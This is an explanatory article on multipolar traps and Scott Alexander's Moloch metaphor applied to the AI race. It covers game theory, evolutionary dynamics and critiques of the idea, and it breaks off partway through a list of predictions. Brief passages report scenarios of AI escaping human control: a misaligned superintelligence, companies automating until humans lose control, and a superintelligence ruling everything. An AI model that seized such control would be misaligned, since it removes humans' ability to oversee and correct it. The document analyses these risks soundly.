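# Multipolar traps and the Moloch metaphor in the competition to build AI

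## What a multipolar trap is

A multipolar trap is a situation in which several competing actors each give up something they all value to keep up with the others, and all end up worse off than if none had given it up. No actor can escape alone, because one that refuses to give it up falls behind. The term is best known from Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander called the forces that produce such traps Moloch, after an ancient god who appears in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", and people now use both terms for the AI race between companies and between states. The underlying idea is older than the essay and belongs to economics and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

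### The fish farms

Alexander's most detailed example comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a critique of libertarianism on Slate Star Codex that reposts a text about five years older. A thousand fish farms, each with a different owner, share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month. Each farm also produces waste that lowers every farm's profit, including its own, by $1 a month, so together the thousand farms reduce everyone's profit to zero. Then someone invents a filter that removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If every owner installs one, the pollution stops and every farm earns $700.

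An owner called Steve gets tired of paying and switches his filter off. He now earns $999 and everyone else earns $699. His neighbours notice and follow him. The same numbers give the profits at each stage:

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 999 | –$299 | $1 |
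| 1,000 | – | $0 |

An owner who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to the pollution he causes, so he gains $299 whatever the other 999 owners do. Each of them loses $1. Once more than 300 owners have switched off their filters, even those owners earn less than the $700 they earned when everyone filtered, yet any one of them would lose another $299 by switching his filter back on.

Steve eventually foresees the result and proposes a Filter Pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and owners start abandoning their filters again. Each owner wants the pact to exist but would rather stay outside it. Alexander's remedy is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone who does not filter. Dividing the water into private lots would not help, because waste drifts across the boundaries. Alexander gives the northern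 cod fishery off Canada as a real example. Fishermen worried about the stock, but none wanted to catch less while competitors caught more, and the fishery collapsed.

### Nash equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing course alone. The mathematician John Nash set out the concept in a two-page paper, *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950). If nobody on the lake filters, the result is a Nash equilibrium, because any owner who installed a filter would go from $0 to a loss of $299. Having everyone filter is not an equilibrium, because any owner could gain $299 by stopping. An outcome can therefore be both stable and bad for everyone. Ruby and Ravid call the trap a "bad Nash equilibrium" in *Moloch*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki.

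The smallest version of the problem has two players. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners who can each confess or stay silent. In the general form, each player either cooperates or defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives 5, 3, 1 and 0 as the usual payoffs. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

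| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting either way, and so does B, so both defect and get 1 each instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. Each player can work this out from their own payoffs alone. The lake is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. Every filter raises everyone else's profit and adds $700 to the total, but each owner always earns more without one.

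Traps differ in how much a lone cooperator stands to lose. On the lake, a single polluter costs each neighbour a dollar. In the two-player table, the sole cooperator gets 0, less than the 1 from mutual defection. In the philosopher Philip Pettit's disarmament example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, one armed holdout can subjugate everyone who gave up their weapons, and they would have been safer if nobody had disarmed. An actor in that situation may defect out of fear as much as greed.

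### The trust dilemma

A small change in the payoffs produces a different problem. In a fable that goes back to Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Game theorists call this the stag hunt, or a game of assurance or trust. It is also called a "trust dilemma."

| Trust dilemma | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
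| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter who knows that his partner will hunt the stag should join him, because 4 is more than 3. If he expects his partner to desert, he should take the hare. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are therefore Nash equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first. Only doubt about each other would keep them from choosing it, but it does not take much. With these payoffs, a hunter should go after the stag only if he thinks the chance that his partner will do the same is above three in four. If the hunt needs five people, and the other four are equally and independently reliable, each must be more than about 93 per cent likely to take part.

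In a stag hunt, a promise can be enough to secure cooperation. If B says he will hunt stag and A believes him, A does best by hunting stag too, which gives B every reason to keep his word. The same happens if B goes first and A can see what he does, because B hunts stag knowing that A will follow. Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt* (2004), allows for a variant in which a hare hunter does slightly better when the other hunts stag, since they aren't competing for hares. A hunter who plans to desert then has a motive to lie, so watching him is safer than taking his word. But if each trusts the other to hunt stag, both will still do so.

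In the prisoner's dilemma, neither making promises nor letting one player move first produces cooperation. If A believes B's promise to cooperate, A's best reply is still to defect and collect 5. B knows this, and would also do better by breaking the promise. David Hume gave an example in which one player moves first. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each would gain from the other's help. But whoever receives help first has no reason to return it, even though he knows the other has helped him, so neither offers any and both lose their harvests.

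Changing the payoffs does work. In the first table, a penalty of more than 2 for defecting would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, and on the lake a monthly fine of $300 would be enough. Someone has to detect the defection and collect the fine, so information matters in a prisoner's dilemma too, but only if it is used to penalize defectors.

Concern for others also changes the payoffs. In a reply on the blog Nintil, a critic argues that Alexander's pessimism depends on assuming people are completely selfish, and that cooperation becomes possible if they are only 95 per cent selfish. This is plausible among friends and relatives, but it would not keep the lake clean. An owner who valued a neighbour's dollar at five cents of his own would weigh about $50 of harm against a gain of $299, and would still switch off his filter. He would have to value a neighbour's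 dollar at about thirty cents to keep the filter running.

### One round or many

A better objection from the critic at Nintil is that true one-off prisoner's dilemmas are rare. People and firms usually deal with each other again, so a player who defects can expect retaliation later.

Whether this helps depends on how the game ends. If both players know there will be exactly ten rounds, both defect in the tenth, because no later round can reward cooperation. Cooperating in the ninth round therefore can't change what happens in the tenth, so they defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people seldom reason that far back. In long games of fixed length, they tend to cooperate until near the end.

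The reasoning starts from the last round, so it fails if nobody knows which round that will be. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 a round, while one who defects gets 5 once and 1 in each round after that. The two choices yield the same average total when the chance of another round is one half, and cooperation yields more when the chance is higher. At 90 per cent, cooperation yields 30 on average and defection 14.

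Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium, however. It yields 10 on average, and a player who tries cooperating with a committed defector gets 9. The four payoffs, 30, 14, 10 and 9, are those of a trust dilemma. Repetition can thus make otherwise worthless promises matter a good deal, provided the players expect to keep meeting and can see what the others did.

Being able to see the other player's moves accurately matters more than it might appear. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments between computer programs that played the repeated game. Both were won by "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. But if two tit-for-tat players each make occasional mistakes, one slip sets off a long run of alternating retaliation, and over a long game their average score falls from 3 to 2.25. The Stanford Encyclopedia's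 entry also reports that tit for tat did worse in later tournaments, finishing fourteenth of fifty in the closest rerun of Axelrod's.

The fish farmers face the same choice every month, so in theory they could keep cooperating. If all of them threatened to switch off their filters for good as soon as anyone did, a deserter would gain $299 once and then lose $700 every month. But the threat would punish innocent farmers along with Mike, and one stubborn or careless owner among the thousand would be enough to set it off. Repetition helps a few players who can watch each other more than it helps a large group.

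### Choice and selection

The players described so far reason their way to defection, but selection can produce the same outcome without any reasoning. Actors who make the sacrifice grow or survive, while those who refuse it shrink or disappear. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) begins with a passage from the economist Armen Alchian, who argued in 1950 that the firms that survive in a market are those that actually make profits, whatever their reasoning or motives.

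Suppose each fish farm owes its bank $400 a month. Owners who filter on principle start to go bankrupt once more than 300 others have stopped filtering, while polluters can pay their debts until more than 600 have stopped. Polluters end up in control of the lake even if no owner ever changes his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes the general case. In a large population whose members meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators always score below the average, so their share keeps falling, and a few defectors are enough to start this decline. The cooperators' share can fall without anyone dying, because people may copy whoever is doing well.

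Choice and selection often work together. Ruby and Ravid give the example of scientists who spend ever more time on grant applications to keep up with their peers, though the total funding stays the same. Each scientist has a reason to keep applying, and anyone who stops soon loses their job to someone who kept applying.

Whether a trap works through choice or selection makes a practical difference. An argument or a treaty can change the behavior of an actor who is choosing, but under selection, an actor persuaded to hold back alone is the next to be eliminated. Selection can also leave a field full of people who never minded the sacrifice and so feel no dilemma. Outsiders will find it hard to tell them apart from people who were simply ambitious all along. But selection works only if holding back causes real losses, and a company with rich backers can absorb those losses for years.

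### The pieces in the AI race

In AI, the actors are companies, above all the frontier developers, which train the most capable models, and states, chiefly the United States and China. The companies compete for customers, investment, skilled researchers and computing power, and the states compete for economic and military advantage. To move faster, they might spend less time testing a model before release, avoid the expense and inconvenience of protecting it against theft, or become less willing to hold it back when tests go badly. Cutting these precautions counts as defecting, and keeping them counts as cooperating. Whether this competition is a trap, and of which kind, depends on facts that the analogy does not supply. If a developer would press ahead even when certain that its rivals had slowed down, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and only enforcement or the expectation of dealing with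 the same rivals for a long time will restrain it. If it would gladly slow down once it knew its rivals had, the obstacle is doubt about what they will do, which credible promises and inspection could remove. Successive model releases look like a repeated game among a few players, unless one of them expects a lead so large that later rounds will not matter. If investors and customers desert cautious companies, selection may favor the less cautious ones, whatever their managers prefer.

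## Alexander's argument and its application to AI

Alexander published "Meditations on Moloch" on 30 July 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and AI companies play no part in its argument. The essay mixes game theory with poetry and mythology. It starts with the question of why people maintain systems they hate and ends with the claim that only a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could free them from these systems.

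### The question in Ginsberg's poem

In "Howl" (1956), Ginsberg asks what "sphinx of cement and aluminum" bashed open people's skulls and ate their imagination. His answer is Moloch, a name he repeats through a long list of prisons, armies, factories and banks. Alexander finds a more general question behind the poem: if everyone hates the system, who keeps it going? He illustrates it with a joke from the *Principia Discordia*, the scripture of a parody religion. A man complains to a goddess that people everywhere are hurting one another. She asks what is wrong with that, if it's what they want. He says everybody hates it, and she replies that they should stop.

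Alexander answers that nobody does. He personifies the system to show how little it resembles a person, who could be persuaded or overthrown. Many readers take Ginsberg's Moloch to be capitalism, and Alexander agrees that capitalism is a large part of it. But it can't be the whole, since his examples include rats, cancer cells and prehistoric tribes.

He then builds a thought experiment on a passing remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a "dictatorless dystopia", a society that survives even though every citizen hates it, leaders included. The imagined country has two rules. The first is that everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day. The second is that if anyone breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one, everyone else must unite to kill that person. Each citizen takes the shocks, and would help to kill a rebel, for fear of the others.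 Obedience is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the system can persist without a ruler.

But nobody in this country is competing for anything. If everyone stopped on the same day, no one would have a reason to start again. The situation is therefore closer to a trust dilemma than to the polluted lake, where each owner would soon want to switch his filter off. Alexander treats the country and the lake as examples of the same problem.

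### Intense and weak competition

Fourteen examples follow. In the first ten, competition is so intense that whoever refuses to make the sacrifice disappears or falls far behind. The purest case is an island of rats. The first arrivals have plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Within a few generations the population reaches ten thousand, the most the island can feed, and some of each new generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it goes extinct. Rats that limit their families or ration the island's nuts also die out.

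A sweatshop owner is in a similar position, except that he can see what is happening. He might like to pay his workers more, and so might his rivals, but whoever raises wages first must also raise prices and will lose customers. Countries also choose under threat, buying missiles that sit unused because a country without them risks invasion. Cancer cells, like the rats, choose nothing. A cell that puts its resources into copying itself outgrows its neighbors until the body dies, and only the immune system keeps more cells from doing so.

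In the last four examples (education, science, corporate subsidies and the US Congress), something outside the competition, usually social stigma, keeps it from ruining anyone, but everyone keeps wasting effort in a way that no individual can correct. Scientists could all adopt better statistical methods, for instance, but the first to do so would report fewer striking results. Each member of Congress serves the voters at home at the expense of everyone else. When Alexander wrote, only 9 per cent of Americans approved of Congress, but 62 per cent of those who knew who their own representative was approved of that person.

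Alexander draws a general principle from these cases. When people compete for one thing, they eventually get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who do so prosper, and the rest die out. Once everyone has made the trade, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up. The process repeats until they have nothing left to trade.

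He thinks the principle also explains why a better world is so easy to imagine. Hardly anyone would object if every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure. That world doesn't exist because people following incentives shaped our institutions, much as terrain shapes a river's course, without anyone designing them.

### What holds traps back

If nothing opposed this process, everyone would already be living at subsistence. Alexander names four things that hold it back: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy people's preferences, and coordination. He regards the first three as fragile and expects technology to weaken all four, because it keeps creating chances to give up a value for a competitive advantage.

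Spare resources let creatures do things that don't help them survive. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the animals that find it have more than enough food until others arrive and breed. The economist Robin Hanson calls the present a "dream time", and Alexander takes this to mean a rare period in which wealth has grown faster than population, leaving people free to pursue art and philosophy. The surplus lasts only while population grows slowly. Human parents need nine months to produce a baby and many years to raise it, but a digital mind could copy itself as fast as it found hardware to run on. Bostrom had made this point in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Unless everyone agreed not to make such copies, those who made them would use up the surplus.

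Physical limits can stop a race to the bottom before it reaches the worst possible outcome. Slaves denied food and sleep would produce less, however much their owner beat them. Stimulants and tracking devices would remove some of these limits, and a robot that doesn't need food or sleep would remove the rest.

Alexander's third restraint is that competitors often have to please someone. Even an Ethiopian coffee plantation fighting for survival can't sell bad coffee or pay wages that nobody would accept. But customers are protected only to the extent that they can tell what they are buying. If a pesticide raises the yield and makes customers ill without their knowing why, competition favors using it. If five workers compete for each job, wages fall. Anyone who neither buys the coffee nor picks it, such as a neighbor whose ancestors are buried under the plantation, has no protection. Alexander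 expects that once machines do every job better and more cheaply than people, businesses will no longer need most people as workers or customers. He expects democracy to weaken in a similar way, as better propaganda lets politicians win votes while doing less for voters.

Coordination is the only one of the four that people create on purpose. It takes an agreement and a way to enforce it. Governments use laws and police, while students can enforce a rule by shunning cheats. But the people who run coordinating institutions compete for jobs and votes, so they can fall into traps of their own. A ruler who answered to nobody would escape this problem but might be a tyrant like Stalin. Alexander sees a trade-off between tyranny and failure to coordinate, with no easy way around it. Technology helps people organize, but it also gives them ways of trading that no authority can trace or stop. Nobody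 could enforce an agreement against a superintelligence stronger than everyone else combined.

### Two endings and the Gardener

Alexander thinks that without an extraordinary effort, this leads to one of two endings. He takes the first from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. In it, someone builds a superintelligence but fails to give it human values, and it turns everything within reach into something worthless. The usual example is paper clips.

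The other ending comes from Hanson, who expects engineers to eventually scan individual human brains and run them as software. These emulations, or "ems", could copy themselves and edit their own minds. In Alexander's version, they compete until they have removed every trait that doesn't help them compete, including the wish to keep such traits. Hanson doesn't call this a nightmare. In a companion post reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged, Alexander quotes Bostrom on a bleaker possibility. Love, hobbies and art may not be the most productive use of a mind's time, and consciousness may not be either. Bostrom's extreme case is "a Disneyland with no children", a society full of technological marvels in which no one is conscious.

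Alexander concludes that one well-governed society could hold out alone only temporarily by banning dangerous research and controlling its markets. Outsiders would go on competing with it, economically and militarily, and it would have to join the race, lose it, or spend more and more of its wealth on defending itself.

Alexander's remaining escape is one that would free everyone from the traps at once. "The opposite of a trap is a garden," he writes, and a garden needs a gardener. He wants that gardener to be a superintelligence that shares human values, rules the whole universe and permanently suppresses all competition. He thinks this is possible because a machine smarter than its designers could design a still smarter one, and so on, so quickly that the first to start would leave every rival far behind. If several started this process at the same time, he says, "we would be super-doomed."

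According to the argument, the worst case is a close contest and the best is one developer far ahead of the others, provided that developer has the right values. The argument therefore doesn't favor a slower race, and a developer that trusted its own values could take it as a reason to hurry.

### How the name reached the AI race

By 2023 people were using the name Moloch to argue for slowing AI development. The name spread in large part through podcasts. Liv Boeree, a former poker champion who trained in astrophysics, talked about Moloch for about half an hour in *Liv Boeree*, a long Lex Fridman Podcast interview that also covered AI. On 16 March 2023 she discussed both subjects again in the Future of Life Institute's *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023). Six days later the institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published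 an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.

The letter described AI companies as locked in an out-of-control race but did not mention Moloch. A month later, in Fridman's interview *Max Tegmark* (2023), the institute's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, blamed Moloch for the speed of AI development. The sociologist Carrigan (2023), in *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...*, criticized Tegmark for invoking folklore instead of discussing competition between capitalist firms.

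Other signatories of the letter gave much the same account without using the name Moloch. For *Why They're Worried*, an MIT course paper that was not peer reviewed, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. They report that only Tegmark named Moloch. Phillip Isola, who studies machine learning at MIT, blamed "market and evolutionary forces" for the race. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers said the companies had no wish to destroy the world, but feared that the winner might take everything and did not trust one another to pause. On his account, distrust is at least part of why they keep racing, as in a trust dilemma. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, offered a different reason, the once-in-a-lifetime chance to be the person who delivers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to match people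 at most intellectual work. Developers driven by that chance would race even if they trusted their rivals. These accounts come from critics who had chosen to sign a public warning, so they are not direct evidence of the companies' motives.

Boeree applied the idea to AI most fully in Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023). In her telling, Google DeepMind once had no competitors. Then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta joined, and each new competitor gave the others a reason to shift resources from safety to progress. She calls competition healthy when it rewards people for doing what is good for everyone, and Moloch when it rewards the opposite. She also likes personifying the problem as a villain, because people can rally against one.

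Daniel Schmachtenberger also comes up often in these discussions. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Daniel Schmachtenberger* introduces him as a founding member of the Consilience Project, which aims to improve public debate. A reading list for Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition* includes his conversation with Boeree, "Misalignment, AI & Moloch". Kristian Rönn discussed the AI arms race under the name "Darwinian demons" in Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025). The name "Moloch" is still in use, as in the Future of Life Institute's *Visualizing Moloch*, a podcast episode of 29 September 2026 in which Tom Cozens was the guest and a short film about the AI race was discussed.

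### From rats to companies

In his essay, Alexander worried that digital minds, or whole civilizations, might compete until nothing of value remained. On the podcasts, Tegmark and Boeree worried that a few companies might cut corners while building the first digital minds. Much of the essay's argument depends on selection, which requires a large population of competitors and plenty of time.

Suppose the rats that give up art leave 5 per cent more survivors in each generation than the others. If they start as 1 per cent of the population, they will need about 190 generations to reach 99 per cent. Even if they left twice as many survivors as the others, they would need about fourteen. The contest between frontier developers is only a few years old, and there are so few of them that one founder's convictions or one lucky discovery can matter more than a small cost advantage. Over such a short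 time, competition has to work mainly through what executives expect to happen, whereas the rats' opinions made no difference to the outcome. An executive who expects to lose everything by waiting may be wrong.

The penalty for holding back is also less certain. A rat that falls behind starves, whereas a company that comes second may still have customers and plenty of money. Coming second is like extinction only if the winner takes everything, which Kuipers thought the companies feared. Until then, a well-funded company has resources to spare, like the animals that find the dead whale. Its sacrifices also may not be permanent. Alexander's rats can return to art only if they reach a new island with food to spare, but a company that has shortened its safety tests can lengthen them again if its rivals agree to do the same.

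Customers protect some kinds of safety, as they do in Alexander's coffee plantation example. A business that buys an AI model will notice if the model keeps making mistakes, and may switch to a competitor. The business has much less reason to pay for precautions against a disaster that would fall mostly on other people, so competition threatens those precautions most.

Having few competitors should make coordination easier. Boeree points out that an athlete with thirty opponents, each with only a 5 per cent chance of doping, can be fairly sure that at least one of them is cheating. If the chances are independent, the probability is 79 per cent. With four opponents it falls to 19 per cent, and four are much easier to watch than thirty. But a single cheat among four could still win the gold medal, and if the prize is control of a decisive technology, the other competitors may not accept even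 a 19 per cent chance of cheating.

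## Does the metaphor explain anything?

The differences between rats and companies raise doubt about whether the metaphor explains anything. Saying that Moloch drives the AI race could mean that any developer who slows down alone will lose, which could turn out to be true or false. It could also mean only that the developers have failed to cooperate, which nobody disputes. Richard Ngo's "Meditations on Mot", a dialogue between two friends, Carl and Allen, argues that the name only describes this failure to cooperate.

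### A god of missing technology

Carl tells Allen that one Canaanite god is to blame for most human suffering. Allen expects to hear about Moloch, but Carl means Mot, the god of death and drought, whom he takes to represent the lack of technology. Carl blames Mot for diseases that nobody can cure yet, for poverty, and for the fact that people still grow old and have never settled another planet.

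Allen finds this odd. He says that no single force is holding technology back. A lack of technology is the default, and people escape it only by hard work. If something specific is in the way, such as a regulator who blocks research, one can blame overregulation without invoking Mot. Carl agrees and asks why the same objections don't apply to Moloch. A lack of coordination is also the default, so, like the lack of flying cars, it doesn't need a god to explain it.

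Allen looks for a difference between the two gods. He says some coordination failures are glaring because everyone involved wants to escape. Carl replies that missing inventions can be just as glaring. People carried heavy loads for thousands of years before anyone made a wheel, and the Romans built toy steam engines without starting an industrial revolution. Allen then suggests that Moloch is also a state of mind, since people who cheat destroy the trust that keeps others honest. Carl says much the same of people who ridicule every new idea until progress stops. Allen also argues that coordination is easier to achieve than technology because people could simply agree to act together. Carl thinks the opposite, because technology has advanced for centuries, whereas making governments more competent or people more trusting is extremely hard.

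Carl has a theory about why Moloch is the more appealing of the two. Alexander treats coordination as a single scale with Moloch at one end and an all-powerful ruler at the other. Carl sees it as more like a long series of inventions. Some, such as free speech and the limited liability company, depended on ideas that most people in history would have found bizarre. Even a good idea then takes years of practical work with everyone it affects. Tyrants can also exploit the means of getting people to act together, as fascist and communist leaders did when they rose to power by praising cooperation.

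Ngo doesn't want to abolish the name Moloch. He accepts that people need a rallying cry, and he thinks blaming Moloch is better than blaming one another. But he rejects Moloch as a cause, "a reason why the world is one way, rather than another." He also thinks the image misleads people about remedies, because picturing an enemy encourages them to look for a single decisive way to defeat it.

His argument succeeds against Moloch as the general cause of every failure to coordinate, but it is weaker against particular traps. Once someone has invented a vaccine, nobody gains by forgetting how to make it, but every owner on Alexander's polluted lake gains $299 a month by switching off his filter, so even a clean lake won't stay clean by itself. That incentive explains the pollution, just as overregulation would explain a stalled drug, and the name Moloch adds nothing to the explanation. To explain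 the AI race, one would have to find out what a developer gains by dropping a precaution when its rivals keep theirs, and what it loses by keeping one when they don't.

### Moloch as an evolutionary process

Jonah Wilberg, in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas*, replies that Ngo has misread the subject of Alexander's essay. Alexander sums up his examples as a race in which competitors who refuse to give up a value die out. Nobody dies out in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose once and collect their payoffs. Wilberg therefore treats the rats, the sweatshops and the cancer cells as the central cases, and admits that some of the other examples fit his reading badly.

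His model, the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma, has a very large population in which each member either always cooperates or always defects. At every step, chance sorts the members into pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each then reproduces in proportion to its payoff. The replicator equation gives the result. If x is the share of cooperators, between 0 and 1, then

rate of change of x = x × (cooperators' average payoff − whole population's average payoff)

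Take the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and gets 3, and otherwise gets nothing, which makes 3x on average. A defector gets 5 with probability x and 1 the rest of the time, which makes 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. The average for the whole population is x(3x) + (1 − x)(1 + 4x), or 1 + 3x − x². Subtracting this from 3x leaves x² − 1, which is the same as −(1 − x)(1 + x). The equation becomes

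rate of change of x = −x(1 − x)(1 + x)

As long as both types are present, x, 1 − x and 1 + x are all positive, so the rate is negative and the share of cooperators falls.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperators' average payoff | Defectors' average payoff | Population average | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 | −0.020 |
| 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 | −0.171 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 | −0.375 |
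| 10% | 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.29 | −0.099 |
| 0% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The decline in cooperation starts slowly, because there are few defectors to multiply, and is fastest when about 58 per cent of the population still cooperates. One unit of time here is how long a small group takes to grow about 2.7-fold if it earns one point more than the average. A population that starts with 99 per cent cooperators takes 2.5 units to fall to 50 per cent and another four to fall to 1 per cent. Only a population with no defectors stays as it is. Defectors do better than cooperators at every stage, yet the average payoff drops from 3 to 1.

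Wilberg compares this decline to the effect of gravity, which physicists also describe with an equation for change over time. He argues that if the share of cooperators shrinks according to a law, a unifying force lies behind the traps after all, and Moloch is not like Mot.

But this result follows directly from assuming that cooperators always earn less and that earnings determine growth. Ngo's critique leaves open whether a real competition has such payoffs. The model also ends sooner than Alexander's argument does. Once everyone defects, the average stays at 1 and nobody has anything more to lose, whereas Alexander's competitors keep finding new things to give up. To reach his conclusion, the game would have to begin again with another value, and each new game would have to be a prisoner's dilemma.

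### Do AI developers fit the model?

Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. If there were five, the share of cooperators could change only in steps of 20 percentage points, and a decision by one company's board could reverse the trend. Companies' strategies are also not fixed, because their executives can read the same theory, foresee the result and change course.

Random pairing is also a poor description of the AI industry, where each developer faces the same few rivals at every release and can remember how they behaved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* describe a model by Nowak and May that shows how much this assumption matters. Each player occupies a square on a grid, plays a prisoner's dilemma with the eight nearest neighbors, and then copies the highest-scoring neighbor if that neighbor did better. Suppose a straight border divides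 cooperators from defectors, with the same payoffs as before. A defector on the border scores 20, from three cooperators and five defectors. A cooperator on the border scores only 15, but the cooperators one row behind score 24. The border cooperators therefore copy the cooperators behind them, and the border holds. The grid doesn't describe AI developers either, since they compete in one market, but the certain decline in Wilberg's model still depends on strangers meeting at random.

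The remaining assumption, that payoffs determine reproduction, comes closest to fitting. Companies don't reproduce, but if money and researchers flow to the fastest developer, or if other developers imitate it, its way of working will spread. The speed depends on how much the race affects a company's fortunes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the equation, every member has a base level of fitness before playing, and the rate of change is divided by the population's average fitness. When half the members cooperate, the rate is −0.17 with a base fitness of zero and about −0.004 with a base fitness of 100, which is 45 times slower. A developer with a profitable parent company or patient backers has something like a high base fitness. Cooperators in an industry of such developers would still lose ground, but perhaps too slowly to matter before the race ends.

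### How intense is the competition?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), argues that people who despair over Moloch are imagining something close to perfect competition. In a perfectly competitive market, many buyers and sellers trade identical goods, firms come and go freely, and everyone is fully informed. The price falls to the cost of making one more unit, and sellers have nothing left over for anything else. In a sequel, *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz argues that perfect competition would destroy every value except the one people compete for, and that competition must be imperfect because plenty of value remains.

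Mowshowitz answers Alexander's examples one by one. He says that most employers pay more than the minimum wage, that scientists have begun to challenge poor statistical methods, and that the United States spent years complaining that its allies' military budgets were too small, which one would not expect in an arms race. He gives no figures for these claims, and Alexander could attribute some of the cases to laws and social norms, which he counts as coordination. Still, the cases suggest that competitors can often refuse to make a sacrifice and survive.

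Mowshowitz also warns that expecting perfect competition can bring it about. Firms that expect their rivals to do anything to win may give things up in advance, like players in a game whose last round is known. In his view, competition can even be worse than perfect when companies invest heavily in a market they hope to control later and can't easily leave. He gives ridesharing and airlines as examples. Investing makes sense for each company until too many others do the same, and then they all lose money. If AI developers are spending now to win a market that will exist only later, they may be competing harder than their small number would suggest.

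Mowshowitz has another explanation for sacrifices that bring no competitive advantage. He suggests that people give up what they value so that others will notice and reward them for it. He says he has not yet justified this claim, but if it is right, a company might drop a precaution mainly to look serious about winning.

José Luis Ricón, the critic on Nintil, makes a similar case against Alexander. A company has to satisfy its workers and shareholders as well as its customers, so it can't sacrifice everything to one goal. Rivals can also stop fighting, as PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com did when they agreed to merge in 2000. PayPal's staff had been working hundred-hour weeks to beat X.com. Ricón finds no general race among countries to relax their pollution rules, although he grants that some have weakened job protection to attract investment.

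He also proposes a solution for the lake, a contract that binds nobody until all thousand owners have signed. Mike can no longer profit by staying out, because without his signature there is no contract and everyone earns nothing. A court would have to enforce the contract, and a stubborn owner could still demand payment for signing.

Ricón's remark about sweatshops bears most directly on AI. The owners may pay low wages because they don't care much about their workers, in which case they are doing what they want and aren't caught in a trap. Someone who sees only the low wages can't tell whether a trap is the cause.

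Both critics make an exception for advanced AI. Mowshowitz concedes that defiance, which has worked so far, would fail against AGI, and Ricón leaves superintelligence and competing digital minds as unsolved problems. But these exceptions concern what the machines might do once they exist. People still run the companies trying to build them, so the critics' objections apply to those companies as much as to coffee growers.

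Wilberg answers that the slack may be temporary, like the food on Alexander's dead whale. Critics who point to widespread cooperation would have to show that it doesn't depend on a temporary surplus. He wonders whether their best examples come from the age of fossil fuels. In *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz had argued that even poor societies could not stay at the bottom. When conditions got bad enough, people stopped raising children, repairing what they had built and defending their norms, and the next shock destroyed the society. A society that lasts must therefore keep something in reserve. He concedes that a static, highly advanced future might have no such shocks.

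Wilberg's answer makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can call any amount of cooperation temporary. The theory may be correct about the distant future and still explain little about AI companies. If their slack lasts twenty years and the race takes ten, they will have slack throughout the race.

### Five predictions

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. For example, if a group is walking to a restaurant and one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times. In Critch's fictional examples, companies automate until humans lose control. It makes little difference whether software replaces the managers or the engineers first, because a company that holds back from automating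 falls behind.

One can explain such an outcome by listing what each company did, or by pointing to the pressure on all of them. Critch considers the two explanations compatible. But the second implies that different executives in the same position would have done much the same, and that is a claim one can test. For the AI race, it leads to five predictions:

1. Developers would rather all slow down than all race.
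2. A developer that slows down alone loses standing to its rivals.
3. Developers slow down when their rivals credibly do so.
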